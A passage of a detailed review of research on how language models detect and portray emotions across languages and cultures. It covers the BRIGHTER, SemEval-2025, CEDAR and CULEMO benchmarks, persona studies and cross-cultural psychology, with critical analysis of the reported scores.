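Muhammad and colleagues tested five large models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-R1 70B. They gave each model eight labelled examples and asked whether a text conveyed a particular emotion. They also trained five small multilingual models, either on labelled texts in the test language or only on labelled texts in other languages, usually from the same family. The table shows the highest macro-F1 that any of the five models reached.

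| Language | Large model, eight examples | Small model, trained on this language | Small model, trained on other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| English | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| German | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Hausa | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Swedish | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Igbo | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Swahili | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
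| Yoruba | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Zulu | 0.22 | No training data | 0.18 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Among the large models, the best score for Yoruba was less than half the best score for German, and the scores for Zulu and Emakhuwa were even lower. Small differences in the table mean little, because rewording the prompt changed some models' English scores by about 0.05.

Training on labeled examples usually helped more than using a much larger model. The best small model beat the best large one in 16 of 23 languages, excluding Romanian, for which the paper prints identical scores for both kinds of training. The gain was largest in Kinyarwanda. In Afrikaans, however, the best small model scored 0.37, while Llama scored 0.61.

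A small model trained on other Germanic languages did almost as well on Swedish as one trained on Swedish itself. The Niger-Congo languages, which include Yoruba, Igbo, Swahili, Zulu and Emakhuwa, benefited least from labels in related languages. The family is large, and Yoruba and Zulu are only distantly related, so labels in one are of limited use for the other. Xhosa was an exception, with a transfer score of 0.31, slightly above the best large model's.

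For Nigerian Pidgin, the researchers trained the small models on Swahili and Yoruba, and one model scored just 0.01. Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English, so English would probably have been a better choice.

### Three possible reasons for a low score

A language may have a low score because the pretraining data contained little of it, because there were few labeled examples to train on, or because its texts and labels were harder than those in other languages.

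A lack of labels can't explain most of the differences between the trained models. BRIGHTER has 2,992 training texts in Yoruba and 2,768 in English, yet the best small model scored 0.33 in Yoruba and 0.71 in English.

A lack of pretraining text is a better-supported explanation for low scores. One of the small models, mDeBERTa, was pretrained on a web collection that includes no Igbo, Yoruba or Emakhuwa, and it scored only 0.10 to 0.12 in these languages when its training labels came from other languages.

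Emakhuwa also allows an unusually direct test, because its texts are checked translations of BRIGHTER's Mozambican Portuguese news headlines. The two sets have almost the same mix of labels and the same amount of training data. Qwen scored 0.40 on the Portuguese headlines and 0.20 on the Emakhuwa ones. Training on labeled examples didn't close the gap, since the best small models trained this way scored 0.46 and 0.21. Translation may have weakened some emotional cues, but most of the difference probably comes from how little Emakhuwa was in the models' pretraining data.

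The headlines themselves are also difficult. Qwen scored 0.56 in English and 0.52 on Brazilian Portuguese social media posts, but only 0.40 on the Mozambican Portuguese headlines. Portuguese has plenty of text online, so something other than a lack of text must explain the low score. For the four stronger large models, the difference between the Portuguese and Emakhuwa headlines accounts for between a third and just over half of the gap between English and Emakhuwa.

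One of those other causes is how often each emotion occurs. Nearly half of the English test texts have two or more labels, so each emotion applies to at least 27% of them on average. In the Mozambican headlines, each applies to about 9%. Suppose that in both sets a model finds 70% of the texts that convey a given emotion and wrongly marks 10% of the rest. In 1,000 English texts, it marks 189 correctly and 73 wrongly, for an F1 of 0.71. In 1,000 headlines, it marks 63 correctly and 91 wrongly, for an F1 of 0.52.

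This may also be why training on other languages worked so badly for English, even though English has plenty of pretraining text. Only 19% of the Swedish texts and 10% of the Afrikaans texts have more than one label, so a model trained on such texts will probably mark too few emotions in English.

Muhammad and colleagues attribute the high scores in Hindi and Marathi to the large share of texts with a single label (77% in Hindi and 69% in Marathi). That can't be the main reason, because 74% of the Igbo texts also have a single label, and almost none of the Emakhuwa texts have more than one. It probably matters more that people wrote the Hindi and Marathi sentences to express an emotion, whereas a headline about a flood, for example, may frighten readers without containing any sign of fear.

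Swahili's low scores are the hardest to explain. Swahili has more training texts than English and far more text online than Kinyarwanda, but the small models did much better in Kinyarwanda. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili as in English, so strong models evidently understand the language. The low scores may therefore have more to do with the Swahili texts or labels. Half of the test texts are neutral, and all the labels come from three people.

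### Understanding the task

Some errors come from misunderstanding the task rather than the text. The models in BRIGHTER usually did better with instructions in English than in the language of the text, especially in Hausa, Marathi and Emakhuwa. The language of the instructions hardly matters for newer models and well-resourced languages. When Piccolo and colleagues translated their Italian instructions into the language of each text, the best zero-shot systems' average scores changed by less than 0.01.

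A model may also fail to label any emotion. In *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection*, Shernazarov, Basnayake and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 14B label texts in nine of BRIGHTER's languages, using three prompts and a majority vote. It marked no emotion in about 97% of the Emakhuwa texts, where it scored 0.02, and 86% of the Zulu texts, where it scored 0.14.

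The researchers then trained the model on 11,214 labelled texts from seven of the languages, which raised its scores to 0.19 for Emakhuwa and 0.27 for Zulu. None of the training texts were in Zulu, so the model must have learned something about the task in general, such as how readily to mark an emotion as present. Both scores are still low, and the researchers conclude that combining several answers can't make up for poor understanding of the language.

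A model can carry over what it has learned about the task from one language to another without further training. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B prompts with labelled examples in one language and recorded the average activity in parts of the model that respond to such examples. They then added this activity to the model while it labelled texts in another language without examples in the prompt. Activity from English prompts raised the German score from 0.17 to 0.44 and the Chinese score from 0.18 to 0.44, slightly more than activity from German or Chinese prompts did.

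The researchers counted only the first token of each answer, so much of the gain may come from the model starting its answer with an emotion word. They also tested only well-resourced languages, and a model with poor Emakhuwa might recognise the task but still be unable to do it.

### Labels from elsewhere

Piccolo and colleagues' results suggest that similar texts and labelling rules matter more for transfer than a shared language. The best training data for a test set often came from the same collection in another language. For example, French Facebook posts were good training data for German ones. A Yoruba news collection might therefore gain more from labelled news in an unrelated language than from labelled social media posts in a related one, though none of these studies tested this.

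Another way to get labels is to have language models write the texts. Borisov (2026), in *Multilingual Multi-Label Emotion Classification at Scale with Synthetic Data*, generated over a million such texts in 23 languages and trained small models on them. When Piccolo and colleagues tested one of these models on BRIGHTER's German texts, it scored 0.56 as released and 0.71 after training on BRIGHTER's German labels. The synthetic labels were not a full substitute, and they are likely to be worst where people need them most, since a model that reads Emakhuwa badly will probably write it badly too. Swahili is the only sub-Saharan African language among the 23.

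### SemEval-2025 Task 11

BRIGHTER also supplied most of the data for a competition that added Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. More than 700 people registered, and 93 teams published descriptions of their systems. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) report the results in *SemEval-2025 Task 11*. In one track, teams could train on labels in the test language, and in another they could use labels only from other languages. The table shows the winning macro-F1 in each.

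| Language | With labels in this language | With labels only from other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| English | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| German | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Swedish | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Igbo | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Yoruba | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Swahili | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The team Pai won the first track in most languages. It combined the answers of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and three smaller models, two of which it had trained on the labels. The winning scores are far higher than those of single models given eight examples, even in Yoruba and Emakhuwa.

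Labels in the same language made the biggest difference in Kinyarwanda, Emakhuwa and Yoruba, and almost no difference in English, German or Hindi. This fits the idea that a model with little knowledge of a language needs examples from it, though Igbo is an exception. The comparison is only rough because different teams often won the two tracks.

The report highlights Yoruba as a language where teams greatly improved on the organisers' baseline, from 0.09 to 0.46. But that baseline was unusually weak. Always choosing the most common answer scored 0.17, and one of the small models in BRIGHTER had already reached 0.33, which the winners beat by 0.13.

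The competition also had a track for predicting how intense each emotion was. The best system's ratings correlated with the annotators' at 0.84 in English and 0.65 in Algerian Arabic.

### Results from newer models

In Piccolo and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model, scored 0.85 on BRIGHTER's German texts without any labelled examples. The test was easier than the one on which the earlier large models scored 0.59, because the researchers kept only texts with exactly one label and only four of the emotions. The model therefore never had to decide how many emotions a text conveyed or whether it conveyed any. A better comparison is with the 0.71 that Borisov's model reached on the same texts after training on the German labels.

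German has plenty of pretraining text, so this result reveals little about Yoruba or Emakhuwa. *Wazobia Eval* (2026) used its own 16 examples in Nigerian Pidgin to test GPT-5.5, which labelled 7 correctly. With so few examples, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

Changing the prompt may improve results in some languages. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Belay, Ameer and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 11 languages from the competition, including Hausa, Amharic and Algerian Arabic. The prompts told the models to consider either the person's physical arousal and its likely cause or the person's judgement of the event. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, these prompts raised F1 by 0.5% to 28.1%, depending on the model and language.

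Sun and colleagues found that models were less accurate when they reasoned about a person's judgement of an event than when they answered directly. Belay and colleagues instead compared this reasoning with another kind of reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning also lowered scores on EXPRESS, so one kind of reasoning could be more accurate than another and still be less accurate than answering directly.

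### Answering as members of different social groups

People who share a language can also read the same situation differently. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (Okawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's answers change when it takes the perspective of a particular group. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios for each of 135 emotion words without using the word itself. Llama 3.1 405B then completed a sentence such as "As a woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is".

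Without an assigned identity, Llama gave the exact word for 15.2% of the scenarios and a word from the right broad group, such as anger or joy, for 87.1%. It was less accurate when answering as a woman than as a man, and less accurate as a Black person than as a White person. It was also less accurate when answering as someone with a low income or little education. When it answered as an Asian person, it often labelled angry, fearful and sad scenarios as shame, and when it answered as a Hindu, it often chose guilt. When it answered as a physically disabled person, it wrongly chose frustration for 26.5% of all emotions.

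Lower accuracy here means less agreement with the emotion GPT-4o had to portray, and some of the answers scored as wrong may be reasonable. People can disagree about a scene for cultural reasons, which is the subject of *Tears or Cheers?* (2026).

To find out whether real people showed the same patterns, Okawa and colleagues asked 60 people to label one scenario for each word, choosing from six emotions. Black participants mistook fear for anger more often than others did, and women more often mistook anger for fear. Llama showed the same tendencies when answering as a member of these groups, though more weakly. The model may therefore have learned some real differences between groups from its training data. The study can't establish this for shame, because only two participants were Asian and "shame" wasn't among their options. A chatbot that assumed an Asian user was ashamed could easily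 be repeating a stereotype.

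## CEDAR: one scene, different emotions in different cultures

People in different cultures sometimes feel differently about the same scene. In East Asia, for example, people associate white lanterns with funerals, while people elsewhere may find them peaceful or even festive. *Tears or Cheers?*, published in January 2026, uses this example to introduce CEDAR, a test of whether language models know which emotions such scenes evoke in speakers of seven languages.

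What a model ought to answer depends on how much emotions vary between cultures, which psychologists still dispute.

### The human evidence

One side holds that evolution gave all humans a small set of basic emotions, such as anger and fear, and that cultures differ mainly in how people name and show them. Its best-known evidence comes from a remote part of Papua New Guinea, where people matched posed facial expressions to emotional situations about as often as North Americans did.

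Constructionists, on the other side, argue that people learn from those around them how to interpret basic bodily states, so "anger" may not be the same emotion everywhere. Recent field studies in other small-scale societies found much more variation, which supports this view. The findings conflict partly because the methods differ. Studies that trained participants first or gave them a fixed list of answers have found evidence for universal emotions, while studies with fewer constraints have found more cultural differences.

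Jackson, Watts and colleagues avoided this problem in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019) by comparing vocabularies. They searched 2,474 languages for words that cover more than one concept. The Persian word *ænduh* means both grief and regret. In a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, *dard* means both grief and anxiety. Persian speakers may therefore think of grief as closer to regret, while Dargwa speakers may think of it as closer to anxiety.

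For each of 20 language families, the researchers worked out which of 24 emotion concepts tended to share words, then compared the resulting clusters. On a scale where 0 is the similarity expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, pairs of families averaged 0.09 for emotion concepts and 0.35 for colour concepts. Anxiety was close to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages, which include Thai, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic languages, which include Vietnamese. Geographically closer families had more similar clusters, which suggests that people inherit or borrow ways of grouping emotions.

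Across the world, valence and arousal predicted which emotions shared a word far better than dominance and three other dimensions did. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions rarely shared a word, though some Austronesian languages use the same word for pity and love.

This result fits the constructionists' earlier argument that valence and arousal are the universal part of emotion. It doesn't rule out basic emotions, because people can use one word for two things they experience differently. For example, English speakers call both chillies and boiling water "hot" but can easily tell the two sensations apart.

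Culture may also affect which emotions people see as similar. In *Cultural attitudes towards the future shape the semantic structure of emotion concepts*, Chaouch-Orozco, Li and Li (2026) had native speakers of 15 languages arrange emotion concepts so that similar ones were close together. They link the arrangements to a culture's attitude towards the future.

Cultures also differ in which feelings people value. *A meta-analytic review of cultural variation in affect valuation* combined 124 data sets with over 31,000 participants and found that cultures differ more in how people would like to feel than in how they actually feel. This could affect any test that asks people to imagine an event, because some people may choose the feeling they would like to have.

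### How the researchers built CEDAR

CEDAR has 1,566 scenes, 400 of which include an image. Each scene appears in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili, which makes 10,962 items. The researchers produced the text scenes in five steps:

1. GPT-4.5 turned descriptions of customs and everyday situations from around the world into about 42,000 short scenes, each with a question about how someone feels.
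2. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the scenes to address the reader as "you" and removed any words that gave away the emotion.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.5 chose an emotion for each scene in each language. The researchers dropped scenes on which the three models completely disagreed within a language, and scenes that got the same answer in every language. After this and some other filters, about 7,000 remained.
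4. The researchers grouped similar scenes and kept the one from each group on which the models' answers differed most between languages.
5. At least five native speakers of each language chose one of 14 emotions for each scene. Their most common choice became the correct answer.

The correct answers therefore come from people, but models decided which scenes people would see. These are some of the results:

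| Scene | Native speakers' answers |
|---|---|
| Female relatives greet each other with kisses on the cheek | Happiness in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili; embarrassment in Chinese and Japanese |
| You finish your urgent tasks early and secretly play games at work | Embarrassment in Japanese; amusement in the other six languages |
| You eat spicy rice and soup dishes with pork | Disgust in Arabic; contentment in the other six |
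| Your mother tells you to give up your other lessons because of cram school | Relief in Chinese; sadness in Japanese, English and Spanish |

The pork dish probably disgusted the Arabic speakers because most Arabic speakers are Muslims and don't eat pork. To answer correctly, a model needs knowledge of religious food rules, not of a special Arabic concept of disgust. Similarly, an American who knew that white lanterns marked a funeral would probably find them sad too. Many of CEDAR's scenes seem to depend in this way on how people judge an event. Jackson and colleagues instead studied whether the emotion words themselves have the same meanings.

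### Scores in seven languages

The researchers tested 17 models from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average on the text scenes, at 47.3%, although the seven scores printed for it average 48.5%. Random guessing would score 7%, and always choosing the most common answer in each language would score 22%. The table shows three of the models.

| Language | Most common answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
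|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Contentment (23%) | 57.5% | 53.7% | 61.8% |
| Spanish | Contentment (22%) | 53.0% | 44.6% | 33.6% |
| Arabic | Contentment (22%) | 51.5% | 46.6% | 49.7% |
| Hindi | Relief (17%) | 51.3% | 47.5% | 44.0% |
| Swahili | Happiness (18%) | 46.5% | 50.4% | 38.3% |
| Chinese | Embarrassment (21%) | 43.1% | 40.3% | 47.5% |
| Japanese | Embarrassment (28%) | 36.3% | 43.0% | 29.6% |

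Claude's score in Japanese is hardly better than the 28.0% it would have got by answering "embarrassment" every time. The scenes with images were harder, and Gemini again had the best average, at 41.1%.

These scores are meaningful only if the correct answers aren't arbitrary, so the researchers had two more native speakers of each language label 100 of the text scenes. Agreement (alpha) was high, ranging from 0.79 in Arabic to 0.93 in Spanish. Speakers of the same language evidently share many answers that the models miss.

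### A tilt towards high-arousal emotions

To find out which kinds of emotion the models favoured, the researchers sorted the 14 emotions by valence and arousal:

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| High arousal | Amusement, happiness, surprise | Anger, disgust, fear, pain |
| Low arousal | Awe, contentment, desire, relief, sympathy | Embarrassment, sadness |

For each of the four groups, they calculated

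bias = (model's answers in the group − correct answers in the group) / all items × 100%.

Suppose native speakers label 200 of 1,000 items with calm, pleasant emotions and a model chooses such emotions for 120. The bias is (120 − 200) / 1,000 = −8%, which means the model chose these emotions 40% less often than people did. The biases for the four groups add up to zero, because every answer missing from one group must appear in another. A model with zero bias can still be inaccurate, since it could choose calm, pleasant emotions exactly 200 times and be wrong every time.

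Most of the models chose high-arousal emotions too often. On the text scenes, GPT-4o's bias toward pleasant high-arousal emotions was +14.2%, and Claude's bias toward unpleasant ones was +10.6%. GPT-4o answered "amusement" more than twice as often as native speakers did and "contentment" 0.6 times as often. Claude answered "anger" 2.8 times as often as native speakers did.

Part of this tilt comes from how the researchers grouped the emotions. They classed embarrassment as low-arousal, which is odd because it can make people blush and their hearts race. The models also chose embarrassment too rarely. Counting it as high-arousal would cut GPT-4o's overall tilt from about 12% to 6%, but Claude's only from about 15% to 12%, mainly because Claude answered "anger" so often.

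OLMo's stories had the opposite problem, with less conflict and surprise than human-written stories. OLMo wasn't among the models tested here, but the results suggest that a model's stories can be muted even if it doesn't underestimate how often people get excited or upset.

### Training text doesn't explain the scores

The researchers conclude that the models haven't learned non-Western emotional norms well enough. Some of the models don't know the language, as with Emakhuwa in BRIGHTER. MiniCPM-V 4.5, a small model, scored 7.6% on the Swahili text scenes, about the same as guessing.

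A lack of text can't explain the stronger models' scores. Japanese has far more text online than Swahili, yet Gemini scored 46.5% in Swahili and 36.3% in Japanese. GPT-4o did better in Swahili than in any language except English, and Claude did better in Swahili than in Spanish. *What Aggregate Accuracy Hides* (2026) tested four models on CEDAR and found that similarly low scores in Swahili could come from very different kinds of failure.

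The paper suggests that training aimed at many languages helps, because the scores of the Aya models, which were trained this way, varied less between languages. But the two Aya-Vision models were not tested on Swahili, the language in which several other models did worst. An older model, Aya-101, was tested on Swahili and scored about the same in most languages, but its average was only 30.5%.

In Japanese, the models had the most trouble with embarrassment. Japanese speakers chose it for 326 of the 1,166 text scenes, compared with an average of 207 across the seven languages. Embarrassment and sadness together made up 34% of the Japanese speakers' answers. The models' bias for these two emotions was around −20%, meaning they chose them less than half as often as Japanese speakers did.

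The translated answer options may have contributed to the difference. The Japanese list has *hazukashisa*, which also covers shyness and shame, so it may suit scenes that an English speaker wouldn't call embarrassing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Spanish word on the list, *vergüenza*, also covers shame, and Spanish speakers chose it for only 187 scenes. The Chinese word, *gānga*, is closer to "awkward", and Chinese speakers chose it for 248. So some of the difference probably reflects how people judge the scenes.

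Prompting in the native speakers' language didn't reliably help. On the Japanese items with images, Gemma 3 27B scored 30.5% with a Japanese prompt, 39.3% with an Arabic one and 44.1% with an English one. The researchers suggest that a prompt in the local language may bring out stereotypes about the culture. But the models chose embarrassment too rarely in Japanese, whereas the most obvious stereotype would make them choose it too often.

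Another possibility is that Gemma follows instructions better in English, as the models in BRIGHTER usually did. The prompt also lists the emotions, so changing its language changes the words Gemma chooses from. Testing Japanese instructions with English emotion words, and the reverse, would help separate these explanations.

### How the choice of scenes affects the scores

CEDAR's scores understate how accurate models are in everyday situations because the researchers chose difficult scenes. Only about a sixth of the original scenes passed the filters, and the researchers then picked the most divisive one from each group.

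*Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) shows roughly how models do without this selection. It used 5,250 events that students in 15 countries had described in the 1990s, each with the emotion the student reported. GPT-4o chose the right emotion from seven options for 74% of the events, and most of the other five models scored 70% or more. The test is easier than CEDAR because it has half as many options. Models may also have seen the events in training, since the collection has been public for years.

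Here too, the amount of training text doesn't explain the results. GPT-4o was right about 80% of the events from Malawi, 69% of those from Sweden and 62% of those from China. Telling the model to answer as a person from China raised its accuracy on the Chinese events to 67%. Across all 15 countries, however, accuracy averaged 74% whether or not the assigned nationality matched the student's.

The filter may also have removed some of the most revealing scenes. If people in different cultures feel differently about a scene but models give the same answer in every language, the models have missed a cultural difference. CEDAR can't detect this mistake well because the researchers dropped scenes that got the same answer in every language.

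Conversely, a model with weak Swahili may misread a scene and choose an odd emotion, making the emotion appear to differ between cultures. The researchers describe no later step that removed scenes on which native speakers of all seven languages agreed. Some of CEDAR's scenes may therefore test reading ability more than cultural knowledge.

### One answer for a whole culture

A small difference in opinion can also look like a complete cultural divide. Suppose three of five Japanese speakers say they would feel embarrassed playing games at work and two say amused, while three of five Hindi speakers say amused and two say embarrassed. The two languages then have different correct answers, although changing one person's vote would make them the same.

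Such disagreement is common. Of the 8,162 text items across the seven languages, 6,477 also have a valid minority answer. When the researchers also accepted the second most common answer, GPT-4o's macro-F1 was 0.76 in English but 0.59 in Japanese and 0.61 in Swahili. So counting reasonable minority answers as wrong doesn't fully explain the differences between languages.

People who speak the same language can belong to different cultures. Spanish speakers in Madrid and La Paz may see the same scene very differently, and so may a devout grandmother and her teenage grandson in the same house. In one scene, you arrive at a courthouse after being selected through a legal process, presumably for jury service. The correct answer is fear in Spanish and awe in the other six languages. This may be because juries play a much smaller part in the courts of most Spanish-speaking countries than in American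 ones, but with only a few annotators, the difference could easily be chance.

The CEDAR paper warns against using the labels as rules about individuals. A chatbot that assumed every Japanese user was embarrassed would often be wrong, since Japanese speakers chose an emotion other than embarrassment for 72% of the text scenes.

### CULEMO: the same questions in six countries

For *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States, Mexico, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Ethiopia and India 400 questions about how they would feel in situations such as leaving a restaurant without tipping. At least five people in each country answered each question, choosing from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral. The researchers chose the questions without first checking whether models' answers differed.

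CULEMO includes the kind of question that CEDAR's filter removes. The paper prints GPT-4's answers to seven of the questions, with the prompt naming the country each time. For six of them, GPT-4 gave the same answer for all six countries:

| Situation | People's answers | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|
| You didn't tip the waiter | Neutral in Germany and the UAE; guilt in the other four | Guilt |
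| Someone wears black to a wedding | Sadness in the US; anger in Ethiopia; neutral in the other four | Neutral |
| Your parents arrange a marriage for you without your input | Anger in the US and the UAE; neutral in the other four | Anger |

These seven examples suggest that GPT-4 often ignores the country even when the prompt names it, though they can't show how common this is. Naming the country in an English prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by at most 6 percentage points. Belay and colleagues report much larger gains for prompts in local languages, including 21% for GPT-4 in Hindi and 9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Amharic. Their tables don't support either figure. When the prompt named the country, GPT-4's score in Hindi fell from 0.41 to 0.40, and Claude's score in Amharic fell from 0.53 to 0.49.

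When English prompts named the country, GPT-4 scored 0.64 on the Mexican answers and 0.40 on the Indian ones. On the Ethiopian answers, its score dropped from 0.54 to 0.29 when the prompts were in Amharic instead of English. As in CEDAR, a prompt in the local language can make a model less accurate.

A model can do well on the German questions just by answering "neutral" often. People in Germany gave that answer to 87% of the questions, so a program that always answered "neutral" would score 0.87, while the best model, Ministral 8B, scored 0.72. This makes it risky to treat high accuracy as a sign that a model represents a culture well, as Belay and colleagues do.

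The German answers may not be reliable. In one question, you learn that you have been accepted to study medicine. People in the UAE and four other countries chose joy, but the German answer was "neutral". Few German applicants would feel nothing at such news. The German annotators may have been careless, or may have chosen "neutral" whenever a situation didn't apply to them.

The measure of agreement between countries has a similar problem. Agreement ranged from 29% for Germany and India to 55% for two pairs, one of which was Germany and the UAE. But people in Germany answered "neutral" to 87% of the questions, and people in the UAE to 58%. Even if the two countries' answers were unrelated, both would be "neutral" on about 0.87 × 0.58 = 50% of the questions. An agreement of 55% is therefore weak evidence that people in the two countries feel alike.

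### Why ratings can agree across languages

Other research has found that models represent emotion much as people do, in both English and Chinese. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features, and looked for features that were active when the models read words related to 26 emotions.

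They then trained a separate statistical model on these features to predict people's valence and arousal ratings for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. Features found in the emotion words of both languages predicted the ratings about as well as the full set, and much better than features from outside the emotion words. A predictor trained on one language also worked on the other, though less accurately. Valence was easier to predict than arousal.

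The features also affected what the models wrote. When Wu and colleagues strengthened the anger features, Gemma's praise for a moving painting turned into "This isn't art, it's an insult!"

Wu and colleagues show that the models contain information about human ratings, but they didn't ask the models to rate the words. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o rated a standard set of images. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal, but varied less from one response to the next than people's did.

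These results are compatible with low scores on CEDAR for three reasons. First, single words leave out the situations in which cultures differ most. "Funeral" is an unpleasant word in both English and Chinese, but only someone who knows the custom will connect white lanterns with a funeral.

Second, valence and arousal are the two dimensions that Jackson and colleagues found in emotion words around the world. Agreement on them is easier to reach than on 14 separate emotions. The CULEMO results also suggest this. When Belay and colleagues reduced the answers to positive, negative and neutral, GPT-4's score on the Indian questions in Hindi rose from 0.40 to 0.62, although fewer options make any test easier.

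The third and probably most important reason is the choice of items. Most words and images are pleasant or unpleasant to nearly everyone, so a model can match people closely overall and still be wrong wherever cultures differ. Suppose Americans and Japanese people feel the same about 950 of 1,000 situations. A model that always gave the American answer would be right for Japanese people 95% of the time, but it would score zero on a test made up of the other 50. CEDAR tried to collect situations like those 50. None of these studies measured how often such situations come up when people talk to chatbots.

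## How models portray the social emotions of two cultures

CEDAR and CULEMO test whether models know what people in different cultures would feel. But people don't always show what they feel. For example, someone can be proud of an exam result and keep quiet about it. Researchers who use models to simulate people from other countries need them to predict both what people feel and what they show. They usually give the model a cultural persona, an instruction to answer as a person from a named culture.

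In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested whether such personas express emotion the way real people report expressing it. They gave six models a survey that psychologists had given to people in the United States, Mexico and Chile.

### Engaging and disengaging emotions

The survey concerns emotions that affect how close people are to each other. Engaging emotions tie a person to others. Guilt is one of them, because someone who feels guilty about letting a friend down usually wants to repair the friendship. Disengaging emotions assert the self. People feel pride when they reach their own goals and anger when something gets in the way. Both kinds can be pleasant or unpleasant:

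| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | Closeness to others, friendly feelings | Guilt, shame |
| Disengaging | Pride, self-esteem | Anger, frustration |

The corresponding table in *Expressing Social Emotions* lists anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging, which is almost certainly a mistake. The paper's own definitions have them the other way round, as does *Cultural Psychology* (Kitayama and Salvador, 2024), a review by two of the psychologists behind the human survey. If the mistake had carried over into the analysis, the results for unpleasant emotions would be wrong, but it probably affects only the table, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat shame and guilt as the engaging pair when they discuss those results.

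The categories may not apply equally well in every culture. Kitayama and Salvador describe an experiment in which Moroccan students reported stronger disengaging emotions after thinking about how they resembled their families than after thinking about how they differed. In cultures that highly value honour, showing pride or anger can earn a person respect and a more secure place in the community.

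### What people said they would show

Cristina Salvador and colleagues surveyed 198 Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans, 598 people in all. The Americans were white and had no Hispanic ancestry, so the researchers call them European Americans. Participants imagined discussing four situations with friends and family:

- they had succeeded in an exam or assignment
- they had done poorly on an important one
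- something good had happened to friends or family
- something bad had happened to friends or family

For each situation, they rated how strongly they would express 12 emotions through gestures or facial expressions, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very strongly). Eight of these emotions are in the table above. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left the other four (happy, elated, calm and unhappy) out of their main comparisons.

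Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans did the reverse. However, Latin Americans gave higher ratings than European Americans to both engaging emotions and disengaging ones, such as pride and anger.

Anger and frustration, more than pride, must also explain why the Americans expressed disengaging emotions more than engaging ones overall. Across the four situations, both groups expressed closeness and friendliness more than pride and self-esteem, and anger and frustration more than guilt and shame. Disengaging emotions can come out ahead overall only if the second gap is larger than the first. Pride and self-esteem exceeded closeness and friendliness only when the person had succeeded at something, and the difference was larger among the Americans. Latin Americans' friendliness stood out most when something bad had happened to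 someone else.

Other research supports the Latin American side of this contrast. Savani, Alvarez and colleagues, in *Feeling close and doing well*, found that people in Mexican settings were more likely than European Americans to report engaging emotions and less likely to report disengaging ones. In *Compassion in Mexico and the United States*, Mexicans saw sharing another person's emotions as a more important part of compassion than Americans did.

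Valuing relationships doesn't always make people expressive, though. Salvador and colleagues ran a second study with about 550 people from Colombia, the United States and Japan. According to the University of Michigan's *Emotional expression is about fostering connections, not asserting individuality* (2023), the Japanese participants expressed pleasant emotions less than the other groups but were more inclined to express guilt and shame.

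All of these people described what they thought they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. The Americans in the first study were also older, averaging 37, while the Mexicans and Chileans averaged about 25. Salvador and colleagues found no systematic effect of age, but about 200 people per country is a small sample for detecting one.

### The models' answers

The six models, released in 2024 and 2025, were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi-4, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 32B and a small OpenAI model listed inconsistently in the paper as GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. Each model was prompted to imagine being capable of emotions and to answer as, for example, a Mexican citizen who was born and lives in Mexico. As in the human survey, the Mexican and Chilean versions were in Spanish.

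Each prompt asked for one rating of one emotion in one situation, so there were 48 prompts per persona. Each model answered every prompt 190 times for each of the three personas, for a total of 164,160 answers (48 × 190 × 3 × 6).

All six models rated engaging emotions higher than disengaging ones for every persona. This matches what the Latin Americans reported but is the opposite of what the European Americans reported. Five of the models had the American persona express engaging emotions more strongly than the Latin American ones. When the American persona had done well in an exam, Gemini and Qwen had it show more closeness and friendliness than pride and self-esteem.

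Five of the six models ranked closeness and friendliness above pride and self-esteem, and anger and frustration above guilt and shame, as the human participants did. Their mistake was in the relative size of these two gaps. For the American persona, the gap between the pleasant emotions was larger than the gap between the unpleasant ones.

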